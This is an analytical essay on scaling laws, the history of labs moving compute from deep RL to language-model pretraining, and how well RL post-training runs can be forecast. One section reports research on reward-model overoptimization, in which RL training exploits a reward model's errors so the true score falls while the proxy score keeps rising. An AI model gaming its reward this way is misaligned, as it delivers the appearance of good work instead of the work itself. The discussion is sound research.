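The scaling law's influence is clearest in the training of GPT-3. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the 2020 paper that introduced the model, says that the scaling-law analysis led OpenAI to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual.

By the formula from January 2020, increasing training compute from 14 to 3,650 PF-days would lower the loss from about 2.33 to about 1.76. A planner at OpenAI could have had that estimate before the run, but no comparable estimate of what the model could do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "larger models will continue to perform better", but they left open whether a lower loss would improve results on useful tasks. They also warned that a smooth curve could hide abrupt changes in ability.

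OpenAI didn't follow the law exactly. For a budget of 3,650 PF-days, the published constants give a best model size of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size. OpenAI chose 175 billion and trained the model on more text than the formula called for. Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out that a smaller model is cheaper to use and that hardware often forces researchers to train smaller models for longer. OpenAI seems to have used the law as a general guide and settled the details according to practical limits.

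Money may have been less of an obstacle than the investment argument assumes. Ganguli and colleagues cite an estimate of several million dollars for training GPT-3, a fraction of the $30 million that Brockman says OpenAI spent on compute in 2017. OpenAI had a billion dollars from Microsoft and could afford to lose several million on a disappointing run. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which would make a forecast worth much more than it was for GPT-3.

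OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" describes "building a deep learning stack that scales predictably" as a large focus of the project. It explains that a lab can't tune a model that size by trial and error, so it has to tune small models and be able to trust that the results will carry over. Predictability in this sense helps a lab carry out a decision to train a huge model. The report doesn't present it as the reason for the decision, though a reliable forecast would have helped with that too.

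### How the people behind the curves explained them

Amodei helped write or guide three documents in four years, and the claim about predictability grew more definite in each. In 2018 the claim was that compute "seems" to help predictably. By January 2020 it was an equation for the loss. In 2022 it was a claim about money, made in the paper by Ganguli and colleagues. Amodei, by then at Anthropic, was one of that paper's three main writers, and Kaplan was also an author.

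They argue in that paper that scaling laws turn model-building from "artisanal trial-and-error" into engineering. This makes the case for spending easier to see and, they add, may help people justify the spending inside large institutions. People who need help justifying a project have probably already decided that they want it.

An appendix lists how developers use the scaling laws. One use is forecasting the cost of a large run. The others are more modest: judging whether greater scale might unlock an ability that small models lack, checking whether a design change still helps in larger models, finding bugs when a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, and comparing models of different sizes fairly. A lab would want to do all four even if its budget were already settled.

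"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" gives an example of an economic forecast that would have steered money away from one use of language models. The researchers asked models of increasing size to predict how people would rate films, without training them for the task. The typical error fell smoothly from 1.06 rating points for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, which was better than a strong conventional method (0.98) but worse than the best specialized system (0.82). Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3. They concluded that nobody was likely to use language models this way for several years.

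The paper comes closest to the comparison with deep RL in a footnote. As an example of how machine-learning experiments are often hard to predict, it cites a study in which Atari agents gave very different results when only the random seed changed. The example supports a point about comparing algorithms, not about budgets. Its authors also had an interest in the paper's overall argument, since Anthropic was a young company that needed investors for large language models.

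Sutskever's account is the most direct and the most recent. In the November 2025 interview in which he called pretraining a low-risk investment, he told Patel that before 2020 researchers had mostly tinkered in the hope of interesting results. After the scaling laws and GPT-3 appeared, he said, "suddenly everyone realized we should scale." He thinks the word "scaling" itself had an effect, because people who heard it knew what to do. He described an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and said research was now coming back.

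He was in a good position to know, but he names the forecast (the scaling laws) and the demonstration (GPT-3) together, so we can't tell from his account how much effect each had. He was also running his own research company by then, and the idea that scale alone no longer wins suited a firm with less compute than its rivals.

In the documents and the recollections, these people praise the predictability of pretraining but do not explicitly contrast it with deep RL. None of them gives deep RL's unpredictable payoff as a reason for moving compute out of it.

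### Other reasons to prefer language models

Several other explanations fit the same broad shift. They differ in what else one should expect to find.

| Main cause of the shift | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Reliable forecasts | The largest commitments follow the curve, and planning papers compare predicted results |
| One model can do many tasks | Labs choose language models even when forecasts are rough, and drop games in which agents are still improving |
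| Text is plentiful | Labs first end the projects that are short of data, and return to RL as text runs out |
| GPT-3's abilities | Other labs move after seeing GPT-3, not after reading about loss |
| Revenue | Spending rises once customers pay |
| Rivalry | Similar models appear close together, whatever each lab knows about scaling |

The end of the Dota project supports the explanation that labs favoured language models for their breadth. OpenAI stopped training its second agent in June 2019 while it was still improving. OpenAI had already beaten the world champions, and it had little use for a stronger player. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that their methods could solve any two-sided, zero-sum game that a lab can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. That is an ambitious claim for RL, but such games include almost nothing a business would pay for, and a perfect forecast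 of Dota skill wouldn't have changed that. OpenAI was also interested in breadth before the scaling law was published. The GPT-2 paper was titled "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners".

Breadth and predictability are hard to separate as reasons for choosing language models, because varied training text helps both to smooth the loss curve and to make one model useful for many things. A lab that chose language models for their breadth also got the smooth curve.

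The supply of text explains some of the labs' other decisions about compute. Sutskever told Patel that pretraining's main strength was that data were so abundant and nobody had to think hard about which to use. In RL, someone has to build an environment for each skill. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led OpenAI's robotics team, gave a similar reason for its closure when the company confirmed it in 2021. He said that progress was fast wherever data were plentiful, and that in robotics they were not. This is the clearest explanation anyone at OpenAI has given publicly for ending an RL project, and it concerns data rather than forecasts. The team's last major result was a robot hand that could manipulate a Rubik's cube, trained on a scale comparable to OpenAI Five. But a shortage of data can't explain the end of the Dota project, since a game program can generate as much experience as a lab will pay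 for.

Revenue is a poor explanation for why OpenAI built GPT-3. Brockman recalled on Cheeky Pint that OpenAI had the model first and then realized it needed a product to keep raising money. The staff wrote down about a hundred ideas, including medical ones, and rejected them because each would have tied the company to a single industry. They decided to sell access to the model and let customers find uses for it. A colleague told Brockman that he couldn't imagine anyone paying for its output, and Brockman thought he might be right. The first paying customer, as far as he remembers, was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. He called GPT-3 "the world's best demo machine" and thought customers could build real businesses only from GPT-4 onwards.

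The founder may have exaggerated how unlikely the product's success once looked, but he had no obvious reason to invent the order of events, which means that OpenAI trained GPT-3 without knowing how it would earn money. Investors' hopes may still have mattered, since investors can finance a model years before it has a customer, and OpenAI looked for a product because it needed to keep them interested. From GPT-4 on, actual and expected sales probably mattered a great deal.

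Rivalry pushed compute towards games as well as text. Jon Victor of The Information writes that Brockman started the Dota project in 2017 partly because he feared that DeepMind would leave OpenAI behind, and that he also wanted a project that would get researchers and engineers to work together. The Verge reports Brockman's testimony that DeepMind was working on a different game but "had nothing" yet, and that this contributed to OpenAI's decision to keep its Dota software private. PC Gamer, citing a filing by Musk's lawyers, reports that Musk personally called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get more compute for the project and secured a discount. These accounts show OpenAI spending heavily on deep RL without a curve to predict the results.

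After GPT-3, rivalry clearly favoured language models. Ganguli and colleagues found a burst of announcements of models with between 100 and 530 billion parameters about a year after GPT-3. The developers included Google, Huawei, Naver in Korea, Inspur in China and AI21 Labs in Israel. They infer that developers had strong economic reasons to build such models and strong reasons of prestige to announce them. A large model can attract researchers, help sell a company's other services or serve national pride. The labs may have been reacting to GPT-3 or to the scaling-law paper, which most of them could have read in January 2020. The timing fits either explanation, because OpenAI published GPT-3 only four months after that paper and a big model takes many months to prepare.

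### DeepMind and Baidu

DeepMind had more success with deep RL than any other lab and had dealt with its difficulties the longest. It still went on to train AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, while OpenAI was working on Dota. It trained its first very large language model, Gopher, in November and December 2020, about six months after GPT-3 appeared, and announced it a year later. If erratic RL results drove labs to language models, DeepMind should have turned to them early.

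This order of events suggests that DeepMind was following an example more than moving away from RL, which it continued to work on afterwards. DeepMind also belonged to Google's parent company and did not have to persuade outside investors, so the argument about low-risk investment may have mattered less there than at OpenAI. Gopher's design does reflect the 2020 scaling law, however, in that it was a large model trained on relatively little text. DeepMind may have taken this split from the formula or copied it from GPT-3.

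Baidu fits the investment argument less well, because knowing that error falls predictably was not enough to make the company act. It had this finding, and the argument that scaling up was low-risk, from Hestness and colleagues more than two years before OpenAI published. Yet its own giant language model, Ernie 3.0 Titan, was part of the wave that followed GPT-3. The older types of network in Baidu's experiments may partly explain the delay.

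### Cause, guide or justification

The claim that predictability steered compute can mean that predictability caused labs to shift their compute, that it determined the size and timing of a shift already under way, or that labs used it to justify a shift afterwards.

The evidence that predictability caused the shift is weak. OpenAI believed in scale before it had the curve, and by Brockman's account learned the lesson from an RL project. It had also seen useful skills emerge from text prediction in 2017, and by early 2019 it had announced GPT-2 and created the company structure it would need to raise billions. DeepMind and most others moved only after GPT-3. The causal claim could still be true of OpenAI because the curves existed before they were published. Its leaders may have seen persuasive ones in the first half of 2019, and they decided to make a language model the company's largest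 run at about that time. It's quite possible that without the curves OpenAI would have trained a somewhat larger GPT-2 and waited to see what happened. That would make predictability one cause among several at one company, a smaller role than it is commonly given.

There is much better evidence that predictability guided the size of the runs. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, cites the analysis in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" as the reason for training a very large model on relatively little text. The same analysis probably contributed to the oversized models that other labs built over the next two years, until the Chinchilla study corrected it. That several labs made the same mistake is fairly good evidence that they used the same source or copied someone who did. There is also a forecast on record for GPT-4. It is less certain that predictability determined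 when the runs took place. The scaling law gave OpenAI a reason not to wait, but the arrival of Microsoft's money in the second half of 2019 would also explain the timing.

Predictability was almost certainly used to justify spending on compute, since Ganguli and colleagues describe this use and Sutskever recalls how much companies liked predictability. The argument could still be sincere. A researcher who wants to build a large model for scientific reasons may need a chart to persuade the person who controls the money, and in that case the chart affects what gets built. By 2022 a single run could cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and few executives would have approved that on enthusiasm alone.

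A contrast with deep RL plays little part in this history. OpenAI ended one RL project after reaching its goal and another for lack of data. It may also have judged that the results of another RL run would be too hard to predict, but nobody involved has said so.

### Records that would settle it

The Musk trial has made many of OpenAI's internal emails and documents public, so better evidence may yet appear. The most useful document would be the dated proposal for GPT-3. If it contains a predicted loss and compares the run with another use of the same machines, such as a larger RL project, then forecasts helped cause the decision to train GPT-3. If it presents the decision as already made and uses the scaling curve only to choose the number of parameters, then forecasts guided the decision without causing it. If the curve first appears in investor presentations after the run had begun, then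 it was used to justify the decision.

Monthly figures for how OpenAI divided its compute among teams from 2018 to 2020 would help nearly as much. A gradual move towards language after GPT-2 would suggest that the models' breadth or impressive results drove the change, whereas a sudden move in the autumn of 2019 would suggest that the scaling law did. It would also help to know what OpenAI showed Microsoft before July 2019, and whether forecasts came up in the discussions about closing the robotics team. For DeepMind, the most useful documents would be from January to May 2020, the only months in which its managers could have known about the published law without having seen GPT-3.

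## Predicting reinforcement learning runs on language models

While labs' largest runs shifted to pretraining, developers kept using RL for a later, much smaller step, in which a pretrained language model writes answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. The first measurements showed that adding compute to this step improved results only slightly and sometimes made them worse, although the results might seem easier to forecast than a game agent's because the model starts with some ability.

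### When more training makes the answers worse

Chatbot developers at first took the reward from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. RL tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models and checked its answers with the large one.

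The large model's score, which counted as the true score, rose at first and then fell. It followed

R = d(α − β ln d),

where d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. (Technically, d is the square root of the KL divergence between the two models.) The score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is 1.8, at d = 4.5. By d = 12.2 the true score is back where it started, even though the smaller reward model still rates the answers more and more highly.

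The decline was fairly predictable. The constant β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could estimate the highest true score that a reward model of a given size would allow. They also tested a simpler alternative to RL, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers. The formula they chose using results up to n = 1,000 still worked at n = 60,000. The amount of comparison data had a less regular effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

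A lab that trusted this forecast would have used it to decide when to stop training. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found little reason to use more compute even before any decline in performance. Its 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 on five tests before RL. With a reward model of the same size, RL raised the average to 52.3 when the model wrote 4 answers to each training question and to 53.0 when it wrote 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the extra answers raised the average by only 0.1 points, from 53.5 to 53.6.

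Larger models also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the trained model grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. The reward kept rising during training, but scores on most reasoning tests soon levelled off. Hou and colleagues concluded that this kind of RL scales less well than pretraining and suspected that errors in the reward model were a cause. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the researchers used more of their newly collected training data.

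### A curve with a ceiling

Developers of reasoning models rely more on rewards that a program can check. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether they could forecast this kind of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

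R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate, the share of attempts that give the right answer, after the model has used an amount C of RL compute. The other symbols are:

- R₀, the pass rate before RL
- A, the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute
- C_mid, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain
- B, the steepness of the curve

If the exponent B is 2, a run has made 1/(1 + (1/2)²) = 80% of its gain at twice the midpoint compute and 20% at half the midpoint. A model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60% would therefore score 36% at half the midpoint, 45% at the midpoint and 54% at twice the midpoint.

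Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training, and every 100 training steps the model tried each of them 16 times. Averaging 16,000 attempts keeps the sampling error below about 0.4 percentage points, which helps explain why the curves look smooth. The researchers usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because the pass rate rises differently early on.

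In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The same test on Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast results up to 45,000.

The 100,000-hour test was easier than it sounds, because a prediction of no improvement after 50,000 hours would have been nearly right. The fitted curve has a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70, so the model had already made 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours. Doubling the compute would raise that to 98%, adding at most 3 percentage points to the model's score.

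The test did help rule out a power law, another plausible curve. Fitted to the same period, it put the ceiling at 100%, but the pass rate levelled off near 65%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500 lowered the power law's ceiling to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

### Early leaders and late failures

Khatri and colleagues ran one recipe three times to see how much chance affects the ceiling. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015, and they adopted a margin of error of ±0.02. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but some changes to the recipe had effects much larger than that margin.

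One of these was a change in numerical precision. In their system, some chips generate the answers and others update the model. The two groups run different software and calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training algorithm divides one probability by the other, so these rounding differences affect the ratio as if the model had changed. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing this fix from the finished recipe, ScaleRL, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the fix still helped Scout. The value of a change can therefore depend on the rest of the recipe and on the model.

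A recipe that improves a model quickly may also level off at a lower pass rate. The table uses the published ScaleRL curves for two batch sizes and assumes that both runs start at a pass rate of 30%.

| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 answers | Batch of 2,048 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 35% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

After 16,000 hours the smaller batch is 7 points ahead, but the larger batch overtakes it at around 38,000 hours. A lab that chose the leader from short trials would pick the wrong recipe for a long run. Khatri and colleagues propose comparing the fitted ceilings instead of the current scores. That works only if the trial is long enough to show where the curve bends. At 8,000 hours the larger batch has made 37% of its gain, and a fit to so little of the curve could easily get the ceiling wrong.

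Some recipes became unstable before they reached a ceiling. The researchers' starting recipe did so after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one based on DeepSeek's method after about 6,000. Instability often came with answers that ran past the length limit, and when 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, performance usually fell and did not recover unless the researchers intervened. Runs with another algorithm, GSPO, sometimes collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier saved version worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout.

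The sigmoid can't predict a collapse because it always rises. Khatri and colleagues claim predictability only for stable recipes, and a lab may not know that a recipe is stable until it has done a long run. The share of answers cut off is a warning sign, but Khatri and colleagues don't offer a formula for when a run will fail.

### What the forecast holds fixed

The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems. The thousand test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the formula predicts the model's pass rate on problems similar to those it trained on. Khatri and colleagues chose the test problems this way deliberately, just as pretraining researchers measure loss on text like the training text. They also found that scores on separate tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition, generally improved along with the pass rate. But in runs with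 small batches, these scores stopped improving early while the pass rate kept rising.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on problems less like the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and separately on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and continued each run to step 350, by which point the run had used nearly twice as much compute. The forecasts held up well over this range for mathematics tests and for the average of five tests, but were less reliable for programming and planning.

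The Berkeley team compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The two fitted about equally well over the first 200 steps, so the quality of those fits did not show which formula would better match the rest of the run. After that, the model trained only on mathematics followed the simpler formula more closely, while the one that also trained on programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicts.

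For example, suppose the true curve is a sigmoid with B = 1, and a lab fits a straight line to results at 0.5, 1 and 2 times the midpoint.

| Compute relative to the midpoint | Share of the gain, sigmoid | Share of the gain, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% |
| 8 | 89% | 100% |
| 16 | 94% | 117% |

If the whole gain is 30 percentage points, the two forecasts differ by only 1 point after the next doubling, which noise could easily hide. After three doublings they differ by about 7 points, and the straight line has passed the ceiling. A test at twice the compute is therefore too small to show which formula is safe to use for predicting a much larger run.

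Cheng and colleagues also explain the similarity mathematically. In their simplified model, RL changes how often a language model chooses each reasoning strategy it already has. Both formulas approximate the resulting scores with an error roughly proportional to the square of the range covered. Over a short enough range, almost any smooth curve would pass the test.

The fitted ceilings were much less certain than the fits themselves. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model trained on both subjects scored 36.7% at step 200. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours, but 38.0% when they counted training steps. For the model trained only on mathematics, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 100%, and the curve's midpoint was at more than a million GPU-hours, although the run had used only a few thousand. The researchers warn against treating these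 ceilings as long-run limits.

Training on mathematics can also improve or worsen a model's other skills. After training on the same mathematics problems, the Qwen model's score on a test of using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while the score of Google's Gemma model rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. A lab could therefore forecast a model's mathematics score correctly without knowing whether the model would improve overall.

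### Adding model size, sampling and pretraining

A lab planning a large run must also choose which model to train and how to use the compute. Several teams have tried to extend the forecasts to cover these choices.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked for a law that covers models of different sizes. They trained Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured the error rate L, the share of test problems the model got wrong. Their formula is

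log L = −k(N)·log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

Here k is how quickly a model with N parameters learns, and E sets its starting level. The value of k reaches half its maximum, K_max, when N equals N₀, and grows more and more slowly after that. The team fitted the law to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict k for the 72-billion-parameter model. The prediction was close, but that model was only 2.25 times the size of the largest one in the fit. Beyond 32 billion parameters, k increased little, and with small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps for the same compute.

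Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama models and found the same form. They also found that training a model on the same problems up to 25 times caused no clear loss of performance, though 100 times was too many. This helps a lab that is short of good problems. Outside mathematics, the training did little for programming and science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

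Tan and colleagues' law sets no limit on improvement short of zero errors, whereas Khatri and colleagues' model seems unable to solve much more than 65% of its problems. Both results can hold if Tan and colleagues' runs ended before improvement began to level off.

Another team, with a different Cheng as first author, studied how to divide the compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, counted compute as the total number of answers the model writes in training:

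C = problems per batch × answers per problem × training steps.

In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models, the best number of answers per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of tests with up to 2,048 answers per problem, using more than 512 brought no further benefit.

Generating many answers to each problem helps for different reasons on hard and easy problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so a problem provides no training signal if every answer is wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 answers have a 15% chance of including a correct one, while 512 answers have a 99% chance. On easy problems, the extra answers make the model more consistent.

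Problem difficulty also affected which training recipe was stable. Two common safeguards, one that keeps the model's answers varied and one that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, helped on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones. Difficulty was defined by how often the starting model solved a problem, so problems that are hard for one model can be easy for a better pretrained one, which may then need a different recipe.

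Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this link between pretraining and RL directly. They used chess to make the experiments affordable. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, trained them on worked examples of reasoning about chess puzzles, and then used RL to train them to solve such puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

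Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, a model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of RL well. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL. The slope of the RL curve rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. If this holds for large language models, a lab could forecast the pretraining loss and use it to estimate the result of the later RL run. A lab that planned a lot of RL would also benefit more from the same pretraining loss.

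The best split of compute between pretraining and RL changed with the budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A weak starting model held RL back at small budgets, and extra pretraining brought smaller gains at larger ones. These results measure the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. When the goal was to solve it at least once in 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

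Shen and colleagues found some of the same patterns in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on mathematical text. They modeled the RL curve as a straight line because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. The Berkeley results show that this line may not hold in much longer runs.

### How this compares with pretraining

Forecasts of RL runs on language models have been tested only over two- or threefold increases in compute. Pretraining forecasts have passed tests over much larger increases, at least 10,000-fold for GPT-4 and more than 1,000-fold for DeepSeek's larger model. Zheng and colleagues' Elo forecasts for video games reached a factor of 100, although those runs were tiny.

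RL forecasts also tend to come from the early part of the same run. A manager with 100 PF-days would have to use about 50 of them before Khatri and colleagues' method could give her a forecast of the kind they tested. She could use it to decide whether to finish the run, but it would come too late to help her decide whether to start. She could still use shorter runs to choose a recipe, as Khatri and colleagues did with trials of 16,000 GPU-hours before their longest run.

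The range is short partly because a model can improve only so much on a fixed set of problems. With B = 2, a model goes from 5% to 95% of its total gain while compute grows only 19-fold. A lab that wants to use a thousand times more compute has to find harder problems or train a better model, and either change starts a new curve. Pretraining loss falls so slowly that labs have been able to follow one curve much further.

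In RL, each subject has its own curve even when the model learns them together, whereas one pretraining curve covers many kinds of text. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming at once, it reached half of its programming gain after 1,675 GPU-hours and half of its mathematics gain after 2,896. But the programming curve was flatter, so reaching 90% of the gain would take about 12,600 GPU-hours in programming and 8,500 in mathematics. Both curves extrapolated well, but neither would have helped much in predicting the other. Khatri and colleagues leave longer tasks, in which a model acts as an agent over many steps, for future work.

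Forecasts depend on the training recipe in both pretraining and RL, but the dependence seems stronger in RL, where a change in rounding moved the ceiling by 9 percentage points and several published recipes failed in long runs. A lab with a stable recipe and plenty of similar problems can now make a useful short-range forecast. For a new kind of task, it first has to find a recipe that keeps working, and the GPU-hours used in that search are part of the compute needed to make the forecast.

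## Why labs raised reinforcement learning spending from 2024

Labs began raising their reinforcement learning (RL) budgets about a year before Khatri and colleagues published the first large study of how to forecast RL runs on language models in October 2025. This timing suggests that labs were willing to commit more compute to RL before they had a scaling law to forecast the results.

### Budgets since o1

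OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition against the compute used in RL. The score rises smoothly along a logarithmic compute axis, but OpenAI left the numbers off that axis. The finished model solved 74% of the AIME problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this method differed substantially from those on pretraining and that it was still investigating them.

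According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, the next model, o3, used ten times as much compute as o1, a figure that almost certainly refers to RL compute. Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. A chart from Grok 4's launch in July 2025, reproduced in Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), suggests that xAI used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

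Chinese developers have published more exact figures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero by RL, without any worked examples, took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. That is 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million GPU-hours, on the same type of chip, for pretraining the underlying model. Khatri and colleagues round the RL run to 100,000 hours and put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI had relied on an outside estimate of about $1 million, or 20% of the pretraining cost, for the finished R1 model, but all of its training after pretraining cost $294,000. Estimates for companies that disclose less could be just as far off.

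By December 2025 DeepSeek's spending on post-training had passed 10% of its pretraining cost, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). In October 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it had spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model and $0.9 million for its smaller one. It gave no figure for pretraining, but the larger model uses 42 billion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the price Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's pretraining, about $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, pretraining the larger model would cost roughly $15 million, about six times what Xiaomi spent on its RL.

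| Model | RL spending | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | $0.2 million | 3.8% |
| o3, April 2025 | 10 times o1's | unknown |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 10 times Grok 3's | about 100%, from xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | unknown | over 10%, including other late training |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, October 2026 | $2.6 million | about 17%, estimated |

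Cursor, which sells a programming tool, may have used more compute to train its Composer 1.5 model after pretraining than the pretraining itself took, according to the blog of Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy.

These figures cover only final runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs are a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A lab's full RL budget also includes failed and exploratory runs, which hardly any labs report.

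### What the labs knew before they spent

Published research on RL scaling was discouraging. *T1* (January 2025) cites several earlier studies, including the one by Hou and colleagues, as evidence that RL improved complex reasoning only modestly and scaled less well than earlier stages of training. Nine months later, when RL budgets were already many times larger, Khatri and colleagues still called scaling RL "more art than science".

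OpenAI had better information than the public. Ord reads a chart from the o3 launch as showing o1's score over a thousandfold increase in RL compute and o3's over a further tenfold increase. The scores rise from about 26% to 88% at a fairly steady slope. If OpenAI extrapolated from o1's scores before training o3, its forecast was probably about right. That tenfold extrapolation would be longer than the twofold and threefold ones in public studies of such runs. OpenAI hasn't said whether it made such a forecast.

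DeepSeek describes a simpler basis for its decision. It first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters and found the results promising enough to "confidently scale up" to one with 660 billion. It doesn't mention a fitted curve, and a curve fitted early in the large run would not have predicted the jump in performance that came after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of the model's answers to about 65,000 tokens.

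Neither lab needed to risk much money. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains". He added that companies were working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described RL spending as generally small compared with pretraining spending, despite incredible gains from RL.

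OpenAI may also have had fewer good alternatives to RL. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their pretrained model, so for 18 months OpenAI's improvements came from later training alone. It also reports that OpenAI had problems with pretraining during this time and has since fixed them, much as gw suggested. A lab that can't make its pretraining runs work has a reason to put compute into RL, even if it considers the gains from pretraining more predictable.

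Competition also contributed to the increase. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists insufficient compute after pretraining as one of three reasons openly available models were falling behind those of the leading American companies. DeepSeek could tell from its rivals' products that reinforcement learning worked, even without seeing their scaling curves.

### Ord's argument that cheap growth must end

The charts that made RL look promising also gave Ord his reason to expect trouble. His argument has four steps:

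1. OpenAI published two charts for o1. One plots the AIME score against RL compute, the other against inference compute, which is what the model uses to write its answers. Each covers about a hundredfold range.
2. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rises from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rises only from about 33% to 66%.
3. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take 10⁴, or 10,000, times the compute.
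4. Labs could afford increases of that size only because RL began as a tiny part of the cost of training. When it costs as much as pretraining, they no longer can.

If RL costs a fraction *s* of what pretraining costs, spending ten times as much on RL multiplies their combined cost by (1 + 10*s*)/(1 + *s*).

| RL cost as a share of pretraining | Total cost after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
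| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 3.75% | 1.3 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |

Ord also checked the slope by comparing models. He found that o3 reached o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as expected if ten times more RL compute improves scores as much as three times more inference compute. GPT-5, whose RL compute is unknown, had a similar advantage over o3.

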